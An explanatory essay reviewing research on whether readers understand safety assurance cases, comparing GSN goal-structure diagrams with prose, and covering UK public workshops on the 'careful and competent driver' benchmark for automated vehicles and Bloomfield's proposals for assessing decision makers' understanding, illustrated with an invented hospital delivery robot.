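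Readers of the original text tended to rate themselves higher than readers of the goal structures did, although they scored lower, and their ratings were only weakly related to their scores. Among readers of the goal structures, those who scored higher tended to rate themselves higher. In a group of ten, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, and only one of the four does. If a larger study confirmed the pattern, it would matter for safety reviews, because a reviewer who realises he doesn't understand the argument can ask for help.

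### One argument as a diagram and as prose

Supporters of GSN often say it helps everyone on a project understand the safety argument. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) repeats this claim and criticizes free text much as Kelly does.

In *Safety Case Notations* (2008), the NASA researcher Holloway argued for writing safety cases as text. He thinks some people, himself included, take in words more easily than pictures. He points out that lawyers and philosophers, who are particularly concerned with arguments, write almost entirely in prose. The clearest safety case that he and his colleagues had found in earlier work was also in prose. He rewrote one goal structure in five text formats: ordinary prose, prose that labels each claim and piece of evidence, an indented outline, a two-column proof like those in school geometry, and nested brackets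 in the style of the programming language LISP.

Here is an invented argument about the hospital's delivery robot, first as a goal structure:

- Goal G1: At night, the delivery robot stops before it reaches a person standing in its path.
  - Context C1: The hospital dims the corridor lamps at night.
  - Strategy S1: Argue that the robot detects the person from farther away than it needs to stop.
    - Goal G2: The robot detects a person from at least 2 metres away.
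      - Solution Sn1: Report of detection trials with the lamps at full brightness.
    - Goal G3: The robot stops within 1.5 metres of detecting a person.
      - Solution Sn2: Report of braking tests on the corridor floor.

And here it is as prose:

> At night, when the hospital dims the corridor lamps, the delivery robot stops before it reaches a person standing in its path. It can do this because it detects the person at more than its stopping distance. Trials with the lamps at full brightness show that it detects a person from at least 2 metres away. Braking tests on the corridor floor show that it stops within 1.5 metres of detecting one.

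The goal structure makes it easier to see which evidence supports which claim. Readers can follow the prose without a key, and they can see from the word "because" how its parts fit together.

Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, argues that assurance should include an assessment of what developers, assessors and decision makers actually grasp about a system. For a goal structure, that involves at least three abilities, which the example can test separately:

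| Ability | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the symbols | What evidence supports G3? | The report of braking tests |
| Restating the argument | Why should the robot stop in time? | It detects people from 2 metres away and needs only 1.5 metres to stop |
| Spotting a flaw | Is there a reason to doubt the conclusion? | The detection trials used bright light, but the claim is about a dimmed corridor |

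A reader could answer every question about symbols and reasoning correctly and still miss the problem with the lamps. Both versions include the words "full brightness", so readers have the information they need if they think to compare it with the claim. The JAXA experiment tested a mixture of these abilities. Its readers had to apply a goal structure to another document, but nobody asked them to find a flaw in the goal structure.

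Holloway's prose version contains a slip that a reader might miss. At one point it says that all identified hazards have been "identified or sufficiently mitigated", when it should say "eliminated or sufficiently mitigated". Every identified hazard has been identified, so the claim as written is true however dangerous the system is. The slip doesn't occur in his other four versions, but he could just as easily have made it inside a box, so it isn't evidence for either side.

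*Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined* (Heavner and Holloway, 2017) adds two more text formats. Heavner and Holloway observe that readers of a diagram have to learn what its symbols mean and where to start before they reach the argument. One of the formats resembles a short paper, with the conclusion first, then a list of the supporting claims, the full argument and a glossary. They cite psychological research in which people who knew little about a subject learned more from fully explicit text, while knowledgeable readers benefited from filling in gaps themselves. If this applies to safety arguments, a nurse and a safety engineer may need different versions of the same case, but the research studied how people learn from texts, not how they judge whether an argument is sound.

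Neither paper tested its formats on readers. Holloway thought that an adequate comparison would be very difficult and that nobody appeared to have done one. Researchers would first have to decide whether it is worse for a sound argument to fail to convince people or for an unsound one to convince them.

### Evidence from similar diagrams

Some researchers have compared text and diagrams for other safety documents. Third-year computing students at Carlos III University of Madrid read two-page excerpts from software standards for aircraft and railways. They saw each excerpt either as text or as UML object diagrams, in which boxes represent the required activities and documents and lines show their relationships. They answered questions such as what information a requirements document had to conform to. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines correctness and completeness.

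de la Vara, Marín and colleagues (2016), in *Do Models Improve the Understanding of Safety Compliance Needs?*, report the pilot, and de la Vara, Marín and colleagues (2017), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Understanding of Safety Compliance Needs with Models*, report the main experiment:

| | Pilot | Main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students with valid results | 15 | 16 |
| Change in score with diagrams | +2% | +17% |
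| Change in score per minute | −24% | +15% |
| Statistical significance | Not tested | Not significant |

The pilot's small gain from diagrams depends on one student who got everything right. Without that student, the average for diagrams falls from 0.58 to 0.53, below the 0.57 for text. The main experiment had a better design, because every student used diagrams for one standard and text for the other, but its result could still be due to chance (p = 0.096). Seven of the 16 students disagreed that the diagrams were easy to understand.

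The diagrams in the pilot worked worst for a question about when a requirement applies. The standards put this information in a compact table, while the diagrams needed at least 14 boxes and 16 links to show it. When de la Vara and colleagues left the question out, the gain from diagrams rose to 15%. For an assurance case, this suggests keeping a long hazard list in a table instead of drawing a box for each entry.

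Results for other diagrams are mixed. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi report that master's students understood security risks better from tables than from diagrams with icons. *A comparative experiment between textual requirements and model-based requirements* (2024) found that engineering students working on a space system did better with models than with text on all four measures. Diagrams vary so much that a result for one notation can't be assumed to hold for GSN.

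Attack-defence trees are closer to GSN in shape. An attacker's goal at the top splits into subgoals, and defences block particular attacks, much as a defeater attacks a claim. In one example, a thief who wants to steal the Mona Lisa can enter the Louvre by a door or a window. An alarm protects the door, but the thief can disable it by getting both a username and a password.

In *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements*, Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues (2024) recruited 25 people by e-mail, showed them a training video and gave them three tests. The first used trees labelled only with letters, so that knowledge of museums or computers couldn't help. In the second, participants answered yes-or-no questions about realistic trees, including whether a tree correctly represented a given scenario. In the third, they extended a tree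 to include something new. Broccia and colleagues concluded that the trees were "sufficiently understandable". They then repeated the experiment in person with 49 other people. *Evaluating the understandability and user acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees* (Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scores were significantly above the thresholds the researchers had set.

The two experiments are reasonable evidence that people can learn to read a tree of goals from a short lesson. Neither had a group that read the same information as text, so the results can't show that a tree is clearer than a paragraph. A reviewer of an assurance case also has to notice gaps without prompting, such as the possibility that the thief could come through the roof, but participants in these tests were told what to check or add.

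In the 2024 study, people who made fewer mistakes also found the trees easier to use, but the 2025 paper reports no significant link between perceived ease of use and performance. This, like the self-ratings at JAXA, is a reason not to judge a notation by whether readers say it is clear.

### Does the notation encourage confirmation bias?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. An author who starts with the goal "The robot is acceptably safe" and then searches for support is clearly at risk of it.

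*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) describes an experiment on whether the notation used for a safety argument influences the argument's structure. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) cites this work as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias, but gives no figures. Any such effect on authors might not extend to readers, who didn't choose the structure and may have no stake in the conclusion.

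The 2019 paper also describes assurance cases at BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products. Between 2010 and 2016 the company prepared six assurance cases for the system. It wrote each argument twice, once in GSN for the auditors and once as a Bayesian network, a diagram that combines probabilities, for its own safety engineers. All six cases satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 case, the company kept GSN but asked its engineers to record every doubt they had, and found more than twenty problems that it had previously missed.

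One of these concerned a rule that programmers must publish the results of an automatic code check whenever they submit a change for review. In earlier years, the safety team had asked whether programmers followed the rule, and they said yes. In 2018 the team asked whether anyone could remember a time when they hadn't. Some programmers then said that people didn't always publish new results when they resubmitted a revised change. This had bothered them for some time, but they had never had a good opportunity to mention it.

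This before-and-after comparison has no control group, and the engineers may have looked harder in 2018 for other reasons. Still, it suggests that the GSN diagrams alone were not to blame, because the company was still using GSN when it found the problems, and the Bayesian networks had not revealed them either. The engineers seem to have found the problems because they asked a different question. No auditor could have found the gap in the code checks by studying the diagram more carefully, because only the programmers knew about it.

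*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that teams who treat a safety case as paperwork tend to write it after the system is finished, when confirmation bias is likely. It argues that better practice doesn't require new notations or tools. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept confirmation bias as a credible objection to safety cases but reject some other criticisms as based on false premises.

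Ladkin (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, objects to the term "confirmation bias". He says that in its original sense it means that people act on a belief, nothing goes wrong, and they become more confident in the belief for that reason alone. His example is his local vicar, who often rushes to the Sunday service by riding a child's bicycle downhill across a street where cars speed. The vicar keeps doing this because no car has ever been in the way.

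Ladkin sees a different problem in readers who accept a safety case because it is hundreds of pages long, honest people worked hard on it and half the mathematics is beyond them. Ladkin also cites a study in which confirmation bias played no role in people's ability to detect logical fallacies. Asking for doubts may help an author who is too attached to a conclusion, but it won't do much for a reader who can't follow the mathematics and needs a clearer explanation or an independent expert.

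### What practitioners say about reading and reviewing cases

Interviews show where people who use assurance cases at work run into trouble, but can't measure comprehension. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine people: two software developers, two safety analysts, a research engineer, two assessors from an American federal agency and two university researchers. They then asked the interviewees to rate the importance of each benefit and difficulty from 1 to 5.

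Of the four benefits, communication and more rigorous thinking about safety were rated highest, averaging 3.86 each. An assessor said that a case lets a manufacturer explain a design to someone who knows nothing about it. Four interviewees found the diagrams easy to understand, but ease of engagement was rated lowest, at 3.14. The averages are consistent with seven respondents, in which case the highest and lowest totals differ by only five points.

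The highest-rated difficulty was navigating a large case, especially in graphical form. Interviewees also said the notation is much easier to read than to write well, because writing a convincing argument takes special skill and experience. Five of the nine recommended combining diagrams with text and tables. One safety analyst puts small GSN diagrams in a written explanation so that later readers can tell why each diagram is there.

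Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 practitioners from their own professional networks, who averaged 16 years' experience in assurance. Seventeen had used a structured notation such as GSN, and 13 had used written narratives. Holloway's prediction that text would eventually become the main form and diagrams an extra has not come true in this group, though prose is still common.

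All 19 interviewees relied on review to gain confidence in a case, but only five described going through an argument step by step to check whether the subgoals support the goal above them. They usually contrasted this with reviews of spelling, grammar or notation. One interviewee thought people put too much faith in peer review generally.

Twelve of the 19 participants had used defeaters and mostly found them valuable, but some worried that leaving answered defeaters in the finished case would invite unfair criticism from readers who don't know the method. A hospital manager who sees "The robot cannot detect wheelchairs" on a diagram might stop reading there and miss the evidence that refutes it. Thirteen participants viewed numerical confidence scores negatively, partly because people unfamiliar with the methods might trust an unreliable number.

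Both studies recruited people who already work with assurance cases, so they probably included few people who find the diagrams confusing. Diemert and colleagues list five earlier studies, from 2008 to 2022. All five used interviews or questionnaires with practitioners, because companies seldom publish real cases.

### An experiment with readers who are not engineers

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people who are not safety engineers read an assurance case for a robot. Authors sometimes write as if it were known how well such readers follow one. *ACCESS* (2024), for example, calls a structured assurance case "vital" for explaining the safety of an autonomous underwater vehicle to non-specialists, but its case study demonstrates the benefits of automation and doesn't test any readers. *Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines* comes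 closer to ordinary users. It describes a controlled experiment on two kinds of diagram for giving a robot its mission, a job that is moving from programmers to end users, but this is a different task from judging whether the robot is safe.

Non-specialists would probably have difficulty following a goal structure. Yu and colleagues note that authors sometimes assume even specialist reviewers know the system as well as its developers do, and a nurse or a visitor would know much less about it than those reviewers.

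A suitable experiment could recruit people who would share a corridor with the hospital's robot, such as nurses, porters and visitors, and some safety engineers for comparison. Half of each group would read goal structures with a key to the symbols. The other half would read prose with exactly the same content, which avoids the main weakness of the JAXA study. Everyone would answer questions on restating the argument and spotting flaws, and the goal-structure readers would also answer questions about the symbols. Participants would also rate their own confidence, to show whether they know when they have misunderstood.

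Each argument would need a sound version and a flawed one, with each reader seeing only one of the two. Otherwise, a reader who distrusts every robot would get full marks for catching flaws. Suppose the results were as follows:

| Format | Readers who reject the flawed version | Readers who reject the sound version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal structure | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Prose | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

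Readers caught more flaws with the goal structure, but it mostly made them more suspicious, and readers of the prose were better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The better format would depend on Holloway's question of which mistake is worse. A hospital that rejects a safe robot loses some convenience, while one that accepts a dangerous robot may injure a patient.

The experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones, such as JAXA's, which had ten readers. If half of the prose readers spot a given flaw and the goal structure raises this to 65%, the researchers would need about 170 readers in each format for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level.

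The choice of flaws matters as much as the number of readers. A careful reader can find the mismatch between bright lamps and a dimmed corridor without knowing anything about robots. A missing hazard is harder to find because nothing in the text indicates it. The hospital's first hazard list left out people falling over the stationary robot, and a nurse who helps patients with walking frames every day might think of that sooner than an engineer would. Including both kinds of flaw in the experiment could show whether non-specialists merely need help to follow a safety argument or can also improve it.

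## What the public and decision makers understand of a safety argument

The British government has studied how members of the public interpret "careful and competent", a phrase that belongs at the top of an assurance case. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its standard for self-driving vehicles. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, this is already the legal benchmark for human driving.

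### What 84 people made of "careful and competent"

For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), DG Cities, Reed Mobility and DJS Research held six workshops with 84 people. Drivers and non-drivers had separate workshops in each of three places: a large city (Leicester), a small city (Stirling) and a group of villages around Acle in Norfolk. Participants talked about road safety, questioned an expert on automated vehicles, and sorted cards that described driving scenarios and kinds of evidence. They filled in a survey before and after the workshops.

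Before the workshops, 33 of 87 people thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for an automated vehicle, and 39 weren't sure. Afterwards, 61 of 84 thought it was reasonable and 14 weren't sure. In between, the researchers showed them a graph that placed careful and competent driving above average driving. The report says people accepted the benchmark only once they understood that it was above average. The increase therefore shows that people will support a high standard when somebody explains it, but not that they would understand the standard from the phrase alone. The researchers also point out that their sample doesn't represent the whole country.

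Participants interpreted the phrase "careful and competent" in very different ways. "There are 15 different opinions about what it means", said a driver in Stirling. One non-driver there thought half of all drivers were careful and competent, while others in the same workshop wanted a standard equal to or above the top 5%. Most drivers thought the majority of British drivers already met the benchmark, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester thought so. Casualty figures mostly reinforced what people already believed.

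These differences could decide whether a car passes. Suppose that 90% of drivers are sober and attentive and crash once per million miles, and the other 10% crash 11 times per million miles. If everyone drives the same distance, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 crashes per million miles. Suppose also that the best 5% crash 0.3 times per million miles. A car that crashes 0.8 times per million miles then gives these results:

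| Meaning of "careful and competent" | Crashes per million miles | Does the car pass? |
|---|---|---|
| An average driver | 2.0 | Yes |
| A sober, attentive driver | 1.0 | Yes |
| One of the best 5% of drivers | 0.3 | No |

The researchers recommended defining the benchmark as the standard of "only" the very best drivers. The government's later draft is closer to the middle row. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a Department for Transport consultation published in June, proposes that any human drivers used for comparison should be representative of those who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the traffic rules. Some participants may therefore have approved a higher standard than the government went on to propose.

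The participants had noticed a real gap rather than misunderstood a technical term. The government had also asked industry and other interested groups in 2025, and no clear definition emerged from their answers. In a goal structure, "The car is at least as safe as a careful and competent driver" needs a context element that states who counts as such a driver, just as the hospital's case defines "acceptably safe" with a limit on strikes. Specialists who have used a phrase for years may forget that it needs defining. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a better definition, based on a driver who qualifies for the training programme for driving examiners.

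### From a benchmark to ten principles

Participants described good driving as behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and leaving space for cyclists, and rarely mentioned crash statistics. The government's draft takes a similar approach. Its ten principles for self-driving vehicles include obeying traffic laws, responding to hazards, behaving predictably and staying within design limits. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

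The principles resemble subgoals under the benchmark, and a reviewer can check them as subgoals. The Department for Transport assumes that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers and will make the roads safer. This step most needs support, because a car could signal, keep its distance and obey every rule during its tests, yet have a rare software fault that causes crashes across the fleet.

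Principle 6, which says that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for everyone, doesn't close the gap because it largely repeats one of the Act's two aims. The consultation rejects a numerical target partly because early trials will be too small to show statistically whether vehicles meet it. A company applying for authorisation will therefore have better evidence for some of the principles about behaviour than for the one about results.

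The draft also has no principle on explainability, which the department thinks other parts of the regulatory system can handle better. Participants cared more about who checks the vehicles. They wanted the government to set the standard and independent bodies to check that vehicles met it, and they didn't want companies to "mark their own homework".

### Understanding, trust and having read the document

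An independent body can also approve a case that its own staff don't understand. In April 2026 Bloomfield proposed assessing the understanding of the people who make safety decisions. Under the principles that British nuclear inspectors use, a safety case is already meant to demonstrate understanding. Bloomfield worries that organisations under time pressure, and software that writes fluent arguments, can now produce a safety case without that understanding.

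He takes his definition from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. To understand something is to grasp it, which means being able to use the information to reason, explain, predict and act. Suppose the hospital wants its delivery robot to use a sloping corridor as well as the flat one, and asks three managers whether it can:

- The first has read the safety case, and remembers that the robot passed 30,000 stopping tests.
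- The second trusts the safety engineer, and says that she approved the robot.
- The third says that the tests took place on a flat floor, so the robot may need more room to stop downhill, and asks for new tests.

Only the third manager has shown understanding in Bloomfield's sense. The second could still make a good decision if the engineer is competent and somebody tells her about the slope.

Elgin's definition allows an argument to include simplifications that aren't literally true, as long as they are "true enough" for their purpose. The calculation behind the 30,000 tests, for instance, treats each encounter with the robot as independent of the others. That assumption may be true enough on a quiet afternoon, but someone who understands the calculation knows not to rely on it at visiting time, when one person stepping aside can push another into the robot's path.

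People think they understand a complex system until they have to explain it step by step, an effect psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Asking people whether they understand a safety argument is therefore not enough. Bloomfield suggests three harder tests: giving reviewers a plausible but flawed analysis from a software tool to see whether they notice the flaw, asking them to retell a formal argument as a coherent story, or asking them to defend the argument without the software that helped them read it.

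He also proposes writing an Understanding Basis, an argument that the available understanding is enough for the decision. In a second document, the Personal Understanding Statement, the people involved set out what they themselves understand, so that others can challenge it.

### A trial at an imaginary robotics company

Bloomfield and five co-authors tried out the two documents in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, published in August 2026. They invented a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people and whose chief executive must decide whether its programmers should use an AI coding agent. Four members of the team played the domain expert and the decision maker over 12 weeks, with no real executive taking part. Their backgrounds included safety engineering, autonomous vehicles, decision strategy and philosophy.

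The decision maker had to understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why this was the right decision to consider. The last of these is easy to overlook. For example, a hospital manager could know everything about a delivery robot but not ask whether a porter with a trolley would do the job as well.

For each of the four, the team wrote tests of five abilities. The table gives one example of each, with an invented equivalent for the hospital:

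| Ability | Test for RobotCorp | Equivalent for the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Rank the parts of the system by how much the top claim depends on them | Rank the scanner, the brakes and the floor surface in the same way |
| Explain | Write one page about the system and its risks for a production-line operator | Write one page for a porter |
| Predict | An expert changes one fact; say which claims become weaker | The hospital polishes the floor; say which claims become weaker |
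| Challenge | Find the errors that an expert has planted in an analysis | Find the hazard that somebody has removed from the list |
| Revise | Say what evidence would change the recommendation | Say what trial result would take the robot out of service |

No one has to understand the whole case. The statement can mark part of it as "warranted deference", meaning the decision maker can't reconstruct that part but knows what it contributes and has good reason to trust the people who can. One test is to ask what the decision maker would do if they learned that those people hadn't understood the risk either.

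The statement also lists whatever the decision maker doesn't understand and records whether the decision depends on each item. The team decided that RobotCorp's chief executive didn't need to know the internal design of the AI model. But the decision did depend on the top claim's figure of 1 in 10,000, and the member who examined the decision did not understand at all where that figure came from. Under the method's rules, such a gap must be closed, covered by warranted deference or treated as a reason not to decide. The statements list seven gaps of this kind and the team settled only one, so a real company that followed the rules would have had to delay its decision.

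The team members had worked on the case, yet found these gaps only when they wrote their statements. One of them warned that a good argument can make people feel they understand it before they do. The team also reports that the wider exercise changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more controls and evidence. These findings are encouraging, but the team was judging its own method and had no comparison group.

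Most importantly, nobody took the 33 tests the team wrote, so the trial shows that people can devise such tests but not whether the tests can distinguish a decision maker who understands from one who doesn't. According to the paper, the tests cover all five abilities for all four subjects, but its list has no "revise" test for the safety argument.

Some of the marking schemes also need improvement. The decision makers would mark several of their own answers, which does little to guard against the illusion of explanatory depth. In one of the tests with planted errors, the decision maker passes by finding every error, and "well-argued false alarms are acceptable". That test should also include a sound analysis, as an experiment on readers did, so that someone who objects to everything doesn't pass.

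The method should carry over to robots fairly easily because none of the five abilities is specific to software. Prediction may be easier to test. A manager could write down how far the robot will travel before it stops on a polished floor, then watch a test. Deference is likely to be harder, especially if the robot uses machine learning to detect people. The manager may rely on a safety engineer, who relies on the manufacturer, who relies on whoever trained the detector. The paper describes a similar chain at RobotCorp, from the chief executive down to the safety engineers, and leaves open how anyone could show that trust in the whole chain is justified.

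### A plain argument or a checker people can trust

Members of the public can't be tested on their understanding of a safety argument before they cross a road. One view is that they should still get the argument itself, in plain language, because they bear the risk and know things its authors don't. Drivers in the Norfolk workshops brought up horses, farm machinery, reversing on single-track lanes and who would keep the sensors clean. A team that developed its car in a city could easily leave some of these off its list of hazards, and local people can only point out the omission if they can see the list.

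Plain writing can also improve the safety case itself. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) notes that insiders often fill gaps in an argument with knowledge they never wrote down, and recommends making that knowledge explicit so that outside assessors can follow the argument.

Some developers publish a version of their safety case for the public. The British government recommended that organisations testing automated vehicles make an "abridged, public version" of their safety case freely available, according to Pinsent Masons' *Driverless cars code strengthened*. TRL's *StreetWise Abridged Safety Case for public road trials of Automated Vehicles*, written for trials in London, is one example. Stålhane and Myklebust (2022) describe separate safety cases for the developers and the public in a Norwegian project on self-driving buses.

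Readers of a short version can't tell what it leaves out. For example, a statement that the hospital's robot passed its stopping tests wouldn't mention any late reactions that the technicians had left out. The document may also be written to reassure. TRL says its version is meant to give assurance that the trial will be safe, which is a different aim from helping readers look for faults. Stålhane and Myklebust note that people's trust in a system doesn't necessarily match its safety, and developed a separate "trust case" to cover the other reasons people trust a bus.

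The other view is that people need a competent, independent body to check the argument for them. Such a body can read confidential test records, question the engineers and refuse approval. Most airline passengers have never read an aircraft's safety case and would gain little from trying. A clear summary might even do harm if it led them to believe they had checked the argument themselves.

The workshop participants seemed to agree. Afterwards, the researchers asked which one type of information they would trust most to show that an automated vehicle was safe:

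| Most trusted information | People (of 84) |
|---|---|
| Independent certification or audit | 35 |
| Real-world safety results | 16 |
| Comparison with a careful and competent driver | 11 |
| Performance in difficult or rare situations | 8 |
| Clear explanation of how the system works and handles risk | 6 |
| Experience from trials | 6 |
| None of these | 2 |

This is weaker evidence against plain arguments than it looks, because people could choose only one answer and none of the options was a safety argument. The non-drivers in Norfolk also called clear, jargon-free explanations essential. The published account of the workshops doesn't mention showing anyone a safety case. Some participants wanted all the data to be public, even though they might not read it, because they would be more confident knowing it was available.

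If the public relies on a checker, the checker has to be able to understand the safety argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that senior government decision makers may not have the expertise to follow technical information. Tests like those written for RobotCorp would arguably be most useful for these officials, because the public has a better reason to defer if the official who signs the approval has passed them. The checker also needs a clear standard. An inspector can't certify that a car is as good as a careful and competent driver until somebody decides what counts as careful and competent driving.

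On balance, the checker is the better answer for the evidence at the bottom of an argument, and plain language for the claims at the top. For the hospital robot, a notice by the lift might say:

> This robot works only in the level 2 corridor, which is flat. The hospital accepts no more than one collision with a person in every 10,000 encounters. People could also trip over the robot when it stops. An independent assessor has checked the collision tests but has not yet checked the warning lights and sounds.

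A visitor who read this couldn't tell whether the test results were recorded honestly, but could ask why the hospital accepts one collision in 10,000 encounters, or report seeing the robot on the slope.
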